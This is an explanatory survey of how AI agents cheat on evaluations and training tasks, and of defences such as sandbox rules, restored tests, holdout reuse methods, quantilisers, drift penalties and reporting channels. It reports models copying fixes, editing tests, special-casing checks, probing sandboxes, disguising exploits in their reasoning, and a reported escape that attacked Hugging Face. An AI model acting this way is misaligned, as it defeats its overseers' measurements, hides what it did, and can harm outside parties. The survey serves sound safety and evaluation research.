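An allowlist of trusted sites is not precise enough, because a site that supplies ordinary packages may also supply the answer. The public registry for the Go programming language, for example, can provide any later version of the project the agent is supposed to repair. Zarov and colleagues kept the registry on the allowlist but added rules that block the project itself and copies of it under other owners' names. This preserves most of the registry's legitimate use, but the added rules are a denylist, so an agent could still download a copy that nobody had listed.

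CAISI had a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It had given agents internet access so that they could install packages. When it reviewed the runs, it found that OpenAI's o3 had read newer versions of the code it was meant to fix and used them to solve two of 498 tasks.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that CAISI responded by running coding tests without any network access. In cybersecurity tests, agents can still install packages and visit listed sites, because CAISI had seen them make legitimate use of documentation and a public database of factorised numbers. The difference seems reasonable, because a coding test can provide the necessary packages in advance and security work involves more looking things up.

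### Restoring files before grading

If the agent can edit the tests, the grader should replace them with the originals before running them. CAISI found that five models had tried to change the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but that none gained anything, because the grader restored the files first. *Maco-RL* took the same precaution.

This measure hinders honest agents very little, because they can still edit their own copies of the tests when a repair requires it, as in the SymPy case. But the grader must restore everything it relies on. Zarov and colleagues describe a test runner that read its result from a file the agent could plant.

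Restoring the tests also doesn't stop an agent from writing code tailored to them. On the same benchmark, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five tasks by removing checks from the program or adding special cases. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests that use different values.

### Checking that honest work still passes

Every restriction described so far can block an honest solution by mistake. In the Avalon-M1 project, 23 environments needed repairs because they blocked honest work or hid its results. Zarov and colleagues warn that such mistakes do more harm in training than a crash would. A designer can discard or repeat a run that crashed, but training treats a zero given by mistake as a real result. If a safeguard wrongly rejects programs that use a certain library, the agent learns to avoid that library.

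Designers can check safeguards against actual runs. A network rule can first log the requests it would refuse while still allowing them, so the designer can see how much honest work it would block. Designers can also repeat a tampering check before blocking anything and re-evaluate each block later, so that one false alarm doesn't shut down the whole session.

Running a single official solution is a weak check of whether a safeguard blocks honest work, as Zhong and colleagues found with KernelBench. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 5% of honest solutions, ten varied solutions will all pass about 60% of the time, and the designer will miss the problem. A designer would need 59 solutions to reduce that chance below 5%.

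### How much hardening achieves

Thaman measured the effect of four such measures on 13 models, separately and together.

| Measure | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | Varies file names, or adds random codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Removes files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
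| Hardened boundaries | Runs the grader outside the sandbox, protects its files and rejects badly formed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Task success barely changed, falling from 83.2% without the measures to 82.8% with all four, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The reductions from the separate measures add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 available, so some exploits must be vulnerable to more than one measure. If the four measures acted independently, together they would leave an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, possibly because an agent facing a single measure can switch to another exploit, which makes each measure look less useful alone than it is in combination.

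Success may have held up because models could often solve the tasks honestly. In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It copied the answers from a precomputed file in two steps, whereas the honest method took about eight. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly. Another reason is that Thaman judged success by recomputing the results on hidden data, so many faked results already counted as failures before the hardening.

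Thaman designed the unhardened version to resemble common practice, with the grading scripts and related files near the agent's own work, so the improvement is a fair estimate of what many test designers could gain. The experiment didn't test leaks through the internet, because no agent had network access in either version. The detector also recognised only known kinds of exploit, so the true exploit rate may be higher than 0.8%. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models improve unless designers keep updating it.

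### When a useful tool is worth forbidding

Programmers ordinarily use project history, package registries and web search. Forbidding these tools may stop an exploit, but it also makes honest work harder and less like the work the designer wants to measure.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker partly by results, and the worker can spend working hours on private activities, such as personal phone calls. The employer can't measure the time spent on these activities but can forbid them. A ban moves those hours to the main job, but the worker will want a higher salary to make up for the loss. The employer should therefore allow an activity if it is worth more to the worker than the lost work is worth to the employer.

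Suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the employer, and *t* hours of phone calls a month are worth 20√*t* to the worker. The worker keeps making calls until another hour of them is worth less than the results-based pay for an hour of work. If that pay is 2, the worker spends 25 hours on calls. The calls are worth 100 to the worker, but the lost work is worth 250 to the employer, so the employer should forbid them. If the pay is 8, the worker spends only about 1.6 hours on calls. These are worth 25 and the lost work is worth about 16, so the employer should allow them.

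Strong pay for results therefore makes bans less necessary. But where good work is hard to measure, such pay would make a worker's income depend too much on luck, so employers can't rely on it and bans are most useful.

Similarly, the designer can leave the whole commit history open to an agent if a grader can reliably distinguish a repair the agent worked out from one it copied. Otherwise, it is better to remove the later commits. Higher pay discourages the worker from making phone calls because they lower measured results, but a bigger reward for passing makes copying a fix more tempting to an agent because copying raises its score.

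Designers can sometimes improve the measurement instead of forbidding the tool. In another Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a compiler. The sandbox contained an existing compiler because the task's final stages needed it. One agent ran that compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. Its submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. The grader already used altered copies of the programs, but the alterations were so shallow that the table still matched all 518. The researchers kept the tool and altered the test programs more deeply, and the table then failed on 98.6% of them.

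A designer can also restrict only part of a tool. Removing the later commits leaves the older history available for ordinary debugging, and blocking the project's own package leaves thousands of others available. Web search is harder to restrict this way because an answer may appear on any page, including one with useful documentation.

When a restriction lowers scores, it can be difficult to tell how much of the drop comes from preventing cheating and how much from removing legitimate help. CAISI's *Background* (2025) describes a test in which Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and many test questions with their answers, and scores fell by about 15%. Scale AI had caught models looking up answers, so cheating probably explains much of the drop. But the block also removed access to any legitimate material on the site, so the designer would have to read transcripts of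 the runs to separate the two effects.

Where access has to stay open, a designer can forbid a particular use of it. In one security test, CAISI told agents not to look up additional details about a vulnerability. It later decided that this rule was too broad, since human researchers often download a program's source code to inspect it. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up exploit code or analyses of the vulnerability. CAISI recommends checking the runs and failing those that break a rule, because otherwise the test penalises obedient agents and rewards those that ignore the instructions.

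Agents could also ask for access when they need it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *prescript* for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Having a person approve each request would be too slow for many thousands of training runs, but it could suit an agent that does a few long tasks for a company.

### When the boundary itself fails

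All these measures assume that the agent stays inside the boundary. In July 2026, several OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that they did this to cheat on an evaluation. Rogero describes that motive as apparent and adds that there were several other victims. OpenAI and two independent research firms reportedly published technical reports the following month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

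A boundary that fails very rarely may still fail eventually, because developers run agents so many times. Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. If each session had a one in a million chance of breaching the boundary, the chance of at least one breach in 100,000 sessions would be about 10%. Training could then make breaches more common by rewarding the sessions that succeeded.

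An escape can harm people who had nothing to do with the test, whereas a copied fix only spoils a score. Designers therefore have to match the strength of the boundary to what the agent could do outside it, even if the test is unimportant.

Attempts to cross the boundary can give designers some warning. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probing the underlying platform in 25 environments, including 23 of 146 sessions in a hacking exercise. They found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. A designer who records only successful exploits would miss these attempts.

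A warning is useful only if developers investigate it properly. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models had misused an internal system for more than two months before a crash in early July alerted the company. OpenAI withdrew the models' access, fixed the faults and continued training. Within days the models found another way to misuse the same system, and the escape followed soon after. The first discovery gave OpenAI good reason to doubt both the boundary and the models, but fixing the known faults addressed only the boundary.

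Closing the easier routes can also make attacking the boundary more attractive. If honest work is impossible and the simple exploits are gone, an attack is the best option left for an agent that optimises only for its score. Checking that an honest solution still passes is therefore a safety measure as well as a test of fairness, although it can't protect against an agent that would still find it easier to score by attacking.

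## Limiting what can be gained through a route that must stay open

A designer can't close every route. An agent in training has to receive scores, so strict noninterference is impossible. A useful agent also needs freedom to try solutions its designer didn't think of, and that freedom lets it try exploits too. The designer can still limit what the agent gains through these routes, either by putting less information into the scores or by limiting how far the agent's choices depart from those of a trusted source.

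### How much a score reveals

Suppose a test has 20 independent, hidden yes-or-no answers, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible keys. An agent submits answers and learns only whether each submission passed, which gives it at most one bit of information per submission. Nineteen submissions can produce at most 2¹⁹ (524,288) different sequences of results, which is too few to distinguish every key. The agent therefore needs at least 20 submissions to be certain of recovering the key.

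An agent that stops early can still guess. If all 2²⁰ keys are equally likely, its chance of naming the right one after ten results is at most 2¹⁰ ÷ 2²⁰, or one in 1,024. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use the same count in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Learning *k* bits about the data before an analysis multiplies its chance of misleading the analyst by at most 2ᵏ, compared with running it on fresh data.

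The figure of 20 is a minimum. If only a perfect submission passes, each failure rules out a single key, and the agent may need about a million attempts. More detailed feedback lowers the minimum. A mark out of 20, which has 21 possible values, lowers it to five submissions, and a list of which answers were right reveals the key after one.

Results that are nearly always the same reveal much less than one bit each. Suppose a checker answers 1,000 queries and raises at most three alarms. There are about 167 million possible sequences of answers, so the whole record carries only about 27 bits. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method called SparseValidate, which stops answering after a fixed number of alarms.

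Counting bits also shows when a limit is useless. If training involves 100,000 runs, pass-or-fail results could carry up to 100,000 bits, far more than most answer keys contain.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Organisers of machine learning competitions have to give entrants feedback on hidden data. On Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions, entrants predict the missing labels of a test set and can submit many times. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of the labels, and the organisers use the rest for the final ranking.

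Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how an entrant with no skill can climb a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard scores entries on 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and the entrant submits 500 lists of random answers. Each list gets about half the labels right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The entrant discards the lists that score below 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest on each label. The remaining lists are right only about 50.6% of the time on average, but the vote combines about 250 of these small advantages, so the resulting list should score about 58%. Starting with 1,000 random lists would raise that to about 61%. On any other data, the combined list would still score about 50%.

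Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of labels behind the leaderboard. Rounding the scores doesn't help unless it is very coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but with 4,000 labels the proof holds even when scores are off by up to 1.6 percentage points. The entrant doesn't need to know which labels count. The attack still worked in Blum and Hardt's simulation, where only 4,000 of the test set's 12,000 labels affected the leaderboard.

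### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and the program then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If that rate is lower than the best one reported so far by more than the step, it reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
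3. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

With a step of one point, an entrant can make only about 100 improvements, however often they submit. Knowing when each improvement came and what the new score was is enough to reconstruct everything the entrant saw. By Blum and Hardt's count, this information takes at most about 2,200 bits for 10,000 submissions. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could have carried almost 120,000 bits over the same number of submissions.

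They prove that, with a suitable step, the reported best error rate is very likely to be within a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true best. This bound hardly depends on the number of submissions, *k*. With *n* = 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the bound by about 11% but multiplies √(*k*/*n*) by ten.

The guarantee is weak for a competition of ordinary size, though. With 4,000 labels, 10,000 submissions and the best choice of step, the full formula still allows an error of about 24 percentage points. The simulated attack is better evidence that the method works in practice. Blum and Hardt tested it against a version that sets its own step, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Even when they adapted the attack to this version, it gained little more than the luckiest random submission would have.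 Each new record is harder to beat than the last, so the attacker learns of very few improvements.

They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The top ten barely changed, and the sixth and eighth entries in the final ranking swapped places. Entrants in that competition had not overfitted much, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it protects one.

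The Ladder also gives honest entrants less feedback. If two submissions disagree on 10% of 4,000 labels, the new one must get about 20 more labels right than the old one before its author sees any change. An author therefore sees the same score after fixing a small fault as after introducing a serious one. This suits a benchmark that developers consult occasionally, but it would be a severe handicap in reinforcement learning, which depends on comparing runs, because most runs would get the same score.

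An entrant with several accounts can also collect several sets of feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that share their results would pose the same problem. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

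### A holdout that can be reused

Analysts can produce inflated scores without trying to cheat. They usually set aside part of their data, called a *holdout*, to check a model built on the rest. The check is reliable the first time, but if they use the result to improve the model and then check again, the model begins to fit the holdout too.

Dwork and colleagues showed this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a model. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout, although no model could have a true accuracy above 50%.

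Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets analysts see the training data but not the holdout, which they can only query through the algorithm. When an analyst asks how accurate a model is, Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. If the difference is within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training accuracy, and the analyst learns only that the holdout accuracy is similar. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

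Let *B* be the budget and *n* the size of the holdout. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if the holdout is large enough, all the answers are very likely to be accurate to within a chosen tolerance until analysts have overfitted *B* times. The number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as *B* grows more slowly than *n*², so questions that reveal no overfitting require little extra holdout data.

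In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good model. The researchers used less noise than their proof requires, so these results don't test the guarantee.

Honest analysts lose some precision. In these experiments, the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points even when nothing was wrong. If several people share one holdout, a careless colleague can also use up everyone's budget.

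Both methods protect a particular sample of hidden data. Their proofs assume that the items in the sample are drawn independently from one source, but a programmer's handwritten tests are not. The methods also do not fix a flawed scoring rule. If a judge accepts a single bracket as an answer, it will accept it on new problems too, and an agent needs only one or two passes to discover this.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

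Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit the search instead. Her *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as human engineers, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. At a *q* of 100% it imitates the source, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions the source might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

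Let *D*(*a*) be the trusted probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the quantiliser's. The quantiliser keeps a fraction *q* of the distribution and scales it up to a total of 1, so *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be whatever harm the score fails to register, which can't be negative. Then

Σₐ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σₐ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σₐ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If the cost is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, the quantiliser's probability of choosing an exploit is at most 1/*q* times the probability under the trusted distribution.

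| Fraction *q* | Limit if the source exploits once in a million actions | Limit if the source exploits 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | None |

The last entry is empty because 5% divided by 1% is more than 1. If exploits score higher than honest work, they fill the top 1%, and the quantiliser exploits every time. Even with a source that exploits in only 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, a quantiliser with a *q* of 10% could exploit in up to 8% of runs.

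Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee of this kind. The designer doesn't know where the hidden cost lies, so it might all fall on the action whose probability the agent raises most relative to the source. Quantilising gets the highest expected score for any given limit on that increase. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem matters more than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem applies when a designer can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

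*Best-of-n* selection, which draws *n* actions from the source and keeps the one that scores highest, gives the same bound. A given action's chance of appearing among the draws is at most *n* times its trusted probability, so 100 draws give the same limit as a *q* of 1%.

The method can also work without human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any state, where the observed reward is false in a few states. The agent visits every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt and 1,000 states exceed the threshold, the agent has at most a 10% chance of picking a corrupt state, while a maximiser might always choose one. If only 100 states exceeded the threshold, the bound would be 100% and would guarantee nothing.

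### What a quantiliser gives up

The bound limits rare good ideas as much as rare exploits. If trusted engineers would produce a brilliant repair once in a million attempts, the method produces it at most once in 10,000 at a *q* of 1%. The method therefore suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a good human is enough.

Repetition weakens the bound, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each of 20 steps at a *q* of 50%, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted source, enough to make a one-in-a-million plan near-certain. Designers can avoid this by sampling whole plans instead of single steps, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the theory to choosing a policy for a task with many steps. But the problem returns when a model is repeatedly trained on its own best outputs, because each round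 starts from the previous round's model. Five rounds that each keep the top 10% can multiply an exploit's frequency by 100,000.

The guarantee also depends on hidden costs never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it fails if actions can also be much better than their scores suggest. Suppose 1% of what engineers do has a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1% has a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out on average, so the engineers look safe. But if the harmful actions score highest, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% takes only those. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

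Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward and stay upright. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

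The quantilisers did better than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. But only one, with a *q* of 1% on the robot task, clearly beat simple imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, because a small *q* discards most of the demonstrations that people have to supply. The pinball set contained 380 games, so the top 1% would be about four.

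### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

Developers who train language models usually apply a softer limit. They start from a *reference policy*, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and reduce the reward as the new policy drifts from it. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each output's probability under the new policy with its probability under the reference policy and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs.

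*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that this penalty favours. If π₀(*x*) is the reference probability of output *x*, *r*(*x*) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

The best policy weights each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose an exploit gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and the reference produces the exploit once in a million outputs. The best policy then uses the exploit about 2% of the time when β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05. A quantiliser's limit on the exploit's probability, by contrast, stays the same however large the exploit's reward is.

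A limit on average drift is also a poor substitute for a limit on each action. Wahi cites a proof that choosing the best of *n* outputs produces a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for 100 outputs. If the reference produces an exploit once in a million outputs, best-of-100 selection can use it at most once in 10,000 times. But a policy trained freely within the same KL divergence could use it about 30% of the time, by concentrating all its divergence on that one behaviour. Wahi likewise concludes that distance from the reference does not by itself show which method is more vulnerable.

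The reference may also be less trustworthy than the people it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference that has learned to imitate a trusted demonstrator. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator can't rule out some actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase. More demonstrations help little, because the safe amount of drift from the reference grows extremely slowly with the data. Quantilisers have the same weakness. If engineers would never use an exploit but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% can use it up to 10% of the time.

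Choosing how much drift to allow is difficult because the score doesn't show when true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with learned reward models, which predict human ratings. In the typical *over-optimisation curve*, the measured reward rises throughout training while true quality improves and then declines, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example. To stop near the peak in true quality, a designer needs a separate measure of it, such as expert review of a sample.

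Wahi cites later work on selection among outputs in which true quality can depart from this curve by improving steadily, declining from the start, or falling and then recovering. A drift limit that worked for one score may therefore be too tight or too loose for another.

### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

More recent methods base the penalty on how well the score tracks the true reward. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed judging this by the correlation between the two over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The score may still be badly wrong elsewhere, and an optimiser is likely to go there. Their method therefore deducts points for visiting situations or taking actions that differ from the reference policy's, and deducts more when the correlation is weaker.

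Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by considering every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the score. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. The problem looks intractable, but they solve the inner part exactly and obtain a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation and *G* the policy's gain in measured reward over the reference. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. With rewards in units of their standard deviation under the reference, the true improvement is at least

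*rG* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *G*²).

Suppose the policy gains 1 in proxy reward and has a χ² of 2. If the correlation is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.46. If the correlation is only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.37, so the true reward may fall. A smaller χ² can restore the guarantee of improvement. If χ² is 1.1, with the same gain and a correlation of 0.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.23.

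Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour than KL divergence. Raising an exploit from one in a million outputs to 10% of outputs produces a KL divergence of only about 1.1, but a χ² divergence of about 10,000. The correlation gives no information about behaviour that the reference never shows, and the worst case there is unlimited. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that avoid such behaviour, which again excludes new solutions as well as new exploits.

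Liu and colleagues report that, in five simulated environments, their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method and more consistent results as the correlation varied. The better worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, since their method maximises worst-case reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets designers see which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

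The main practical difficulty is choosing *r*. Nobody can calculate the correlation without knowing the true reward, so designers must estimate it, perhaps by having experts judge a sample of the reference policy's work. Setting *r* too high voids the guarantee, while setting it too low keeps the policy so close to the reference that it learns little. The guarantee also covers only improvement over the reference. If the reference already exploits in 5% of its runs, a policy can satisfy the formula and still exploit.

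## Agents that leave an open route alone

Designers who close routes, or limit what an agent can gain from them, assume that the agent will exploit any route left open. The argument for expecting this also depends on its fourth premise, that nothing in the agent counts against taking the route. If designers could build agents for which that premise is false, they could rely less on perfect graders and sandboxes, and could leave more of the useful tools available.

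### Not running the search

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that the design of an advanced AI should never bring it into conflict with the people who operate it. He says that if designers don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first ask how to build one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it got access. They should still disconnect it, but only as a fallback. He compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though they don't plan for that to happen.

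He treats an AI as a search for strategies. If an AI is looking for a way past a safeguard, its designers have started a search and are relying on it to find nothing, although they can't list everything it might try.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of avoiding a bad outcome. *Directing* an AI means giving it the right aims in some domain, so that its designers don't mind if its search succeeds. *Limiting* it means getting it not to think or act in domains where its aims might be wrong. *Opposing* it means trying to stop it from succeeding, on the assumption that it would do the wrong thing if it could.

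In the bug-fixing task, a directed agent would use the project's history to find out when the bug appeared but would not copy the official fix. A limited agent would leave the history alone until a designer approved its use. An opposed agent would copy the fix if it could, so the designer deletes the later commits. Most measures that developers use on coding agents, including sandboxes and network blocks, are forms of opposition.

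Nobody knows how to apply the principle reliably. Arbital's example is again an AI with a reason to avoid shutdown, this time by a button. If designers make it want the button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want it pressed, it may try to influence what people want. Limiting is difficult too, because an AI that models the world accurately will probably represent the button. Coding agents raise a milder version of the problem, because a wide search for ways to pass the tests also covers exploits.

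### What instructions achieve

The easiest way to discourage an exploit is to tell the agent not to use it. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found that such instructions barely reduced exploit rates. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a course participant's small rerun of one METR task. OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a script that trains a language model while still producing almost the same model. It exploited the task in all ten runs, for example by planning to copy the finished model instead of training one. Adding a sentence that ruled out copying made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the exploits to three runs in ten.

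This was one task with a single language model as judge, but the contrast is suggestive. A warning of disqualification can work by changing the reward the agent expects, without giving it any objection to cheating. As in the earlier example of detection and penalties, an agent that thinks it will probably lose the reward if it cheats may do better to work honestly. It would go back to cheating once it stopped believing the warning.

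Newer models respond more to instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles each. The agent had to find a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a deliberate weakness in a program. It could instead cheat by searching the web for a published solution or looking for the flag in its own test environment. The researchers ran every puzzle under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. The ordinary set told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and named both ways of cheating. The severe set listed the banned actions in detail and warned that any of them meant automatic failure.

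| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Puzzles solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

The ordinary row covers 21 models, because one model ended most of its runs without attempting the puzzle.

On average, agents solved more puzzles legitimately when they were told not to cheat, presumably because some would otherwise have looked up the answer before trying. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of the puzzles when given no instruction, 8.7% with the ordinary instruction and none with the severe one. Its honest solutions rose from 8 to 20 with the ordinary instruction, but fell to 14 with the severe one. The severe wording may have discouraged it from using some legitimate methods, but the study ran each puzzle only once per instruction,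 so the fall could also be partly luck.

Some models appeared to cheat more when told not to. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 puzzles with no instruction against it, 16 with the ordinary instruction and none with the severe one. Kouremetis wrote in a 2026 blog post, also called *Every Model Cheats*, that four models showed such a backfire effect. The full paper treats the increases as noise, which is the safer reading because two runs of the same model can easily differ by four puzzles.

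There is better evidence that some agents changed their method. Cases of cheating by web search fell from 161 with no instruction to 25 with the severe one, while cases of searching the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the environment began to do so. This resembles a switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, but the instruction had banned both methods, so the agents were not exploiting a gap in its wording. In seven runs under the severe instruction, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

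Some of the agents behind the 33% rate without an instruction may have treated looking up a solution as allowed, because they had web search and no rule against using it. If so, part of the fall under the ordinary instruction came from a clearer task rather than a weaker tendency to cheat. That ambiguity can't explain the 8.5% rate that remained under the severe instruction.

### Giving the agent a way to report a broken task

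An agent that can't pass its tests honestly has little to lose by cheating. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would report faulty tests if they had an easy way to do so. She gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests either rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. She counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or altered the test files. Agents hardly ever did either on nine similar problems with correct tests.

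Some agents received a tool for sending a report to an independent authority. Some received a written policy prohibiting fixed answers and changes to the tests. Each figure below comes from 360 runs.

| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A one-sentence instruction | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

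With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The share of problems that agents solved correctly barely changed, from 50.6% to 52.5%. Of the 154 reports that agents sent, 153 identified the real fault, and only two came from runs that also involved reward hacking.

The agents could have reported the faults in the tests when they submitted their answers, without any tool, but they often didn't. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213. A designer who learns of the fault can repair the task, which helps more than stopping one agent from exploiting it.

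The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the instructions that came with it also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. The definition of reward hacking is also strict, and in 70 of the 193 cases outside the one-sentence group, the agent altered a test file but submitted a correct solution. Some designers might have welcomed the change where the test was wrong.

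Gomez connects the experiment to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Some of the models' tasks were impossible as configured, and they looked for ways around the faults instead of reporting them. In its review, OpenAI named difficult tasks without a safe exit as a contributing problem, and proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping.

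Agents could exploit such a reward too. In the earlier example, an honest attempt at a hard task was worth 2. If any report of a fault earned 3, an agent would do better to report every hard task as broken, so somebody would have to check the reports. The agents in Gomez's experiment earned nothing for reporting, and their reports may become less accurate if training rewards reporting.

### When training rewards what the rules forbid

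Instructions are less likely to work during training, because training can reward the agent for disobeying them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small models on hard programming problems with a flawed grader. For example, a program could end the test run early and make it look like a success. The researchers told the models about the flaws and varied the rest of the instruction, from a request to exploit them to a prohibition. All the models learned to exploit the grader under every wording, though prohibitions delayed the exploits and modestly reduced them.

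A prohibition may only delay the spread of exploits. In the earlier example of selection in training, exploits grew from 1% of runs to half in four rounds. If a prohibition cut the starting share to 0.01%, they would still make up half of all runs after eight rounds. The models in this experiment hardly ever solved the problems honestly, which gave exploits an even larger advantage.

Under the prohibitions, two of the models hid or disguised nearly all their exploits in their written reasoning. One of them tended to describe ending the test run early as a way to prevent reward hacking. When the researchers asked about the same trick in general terms, the model still correctly called it a reward hack.

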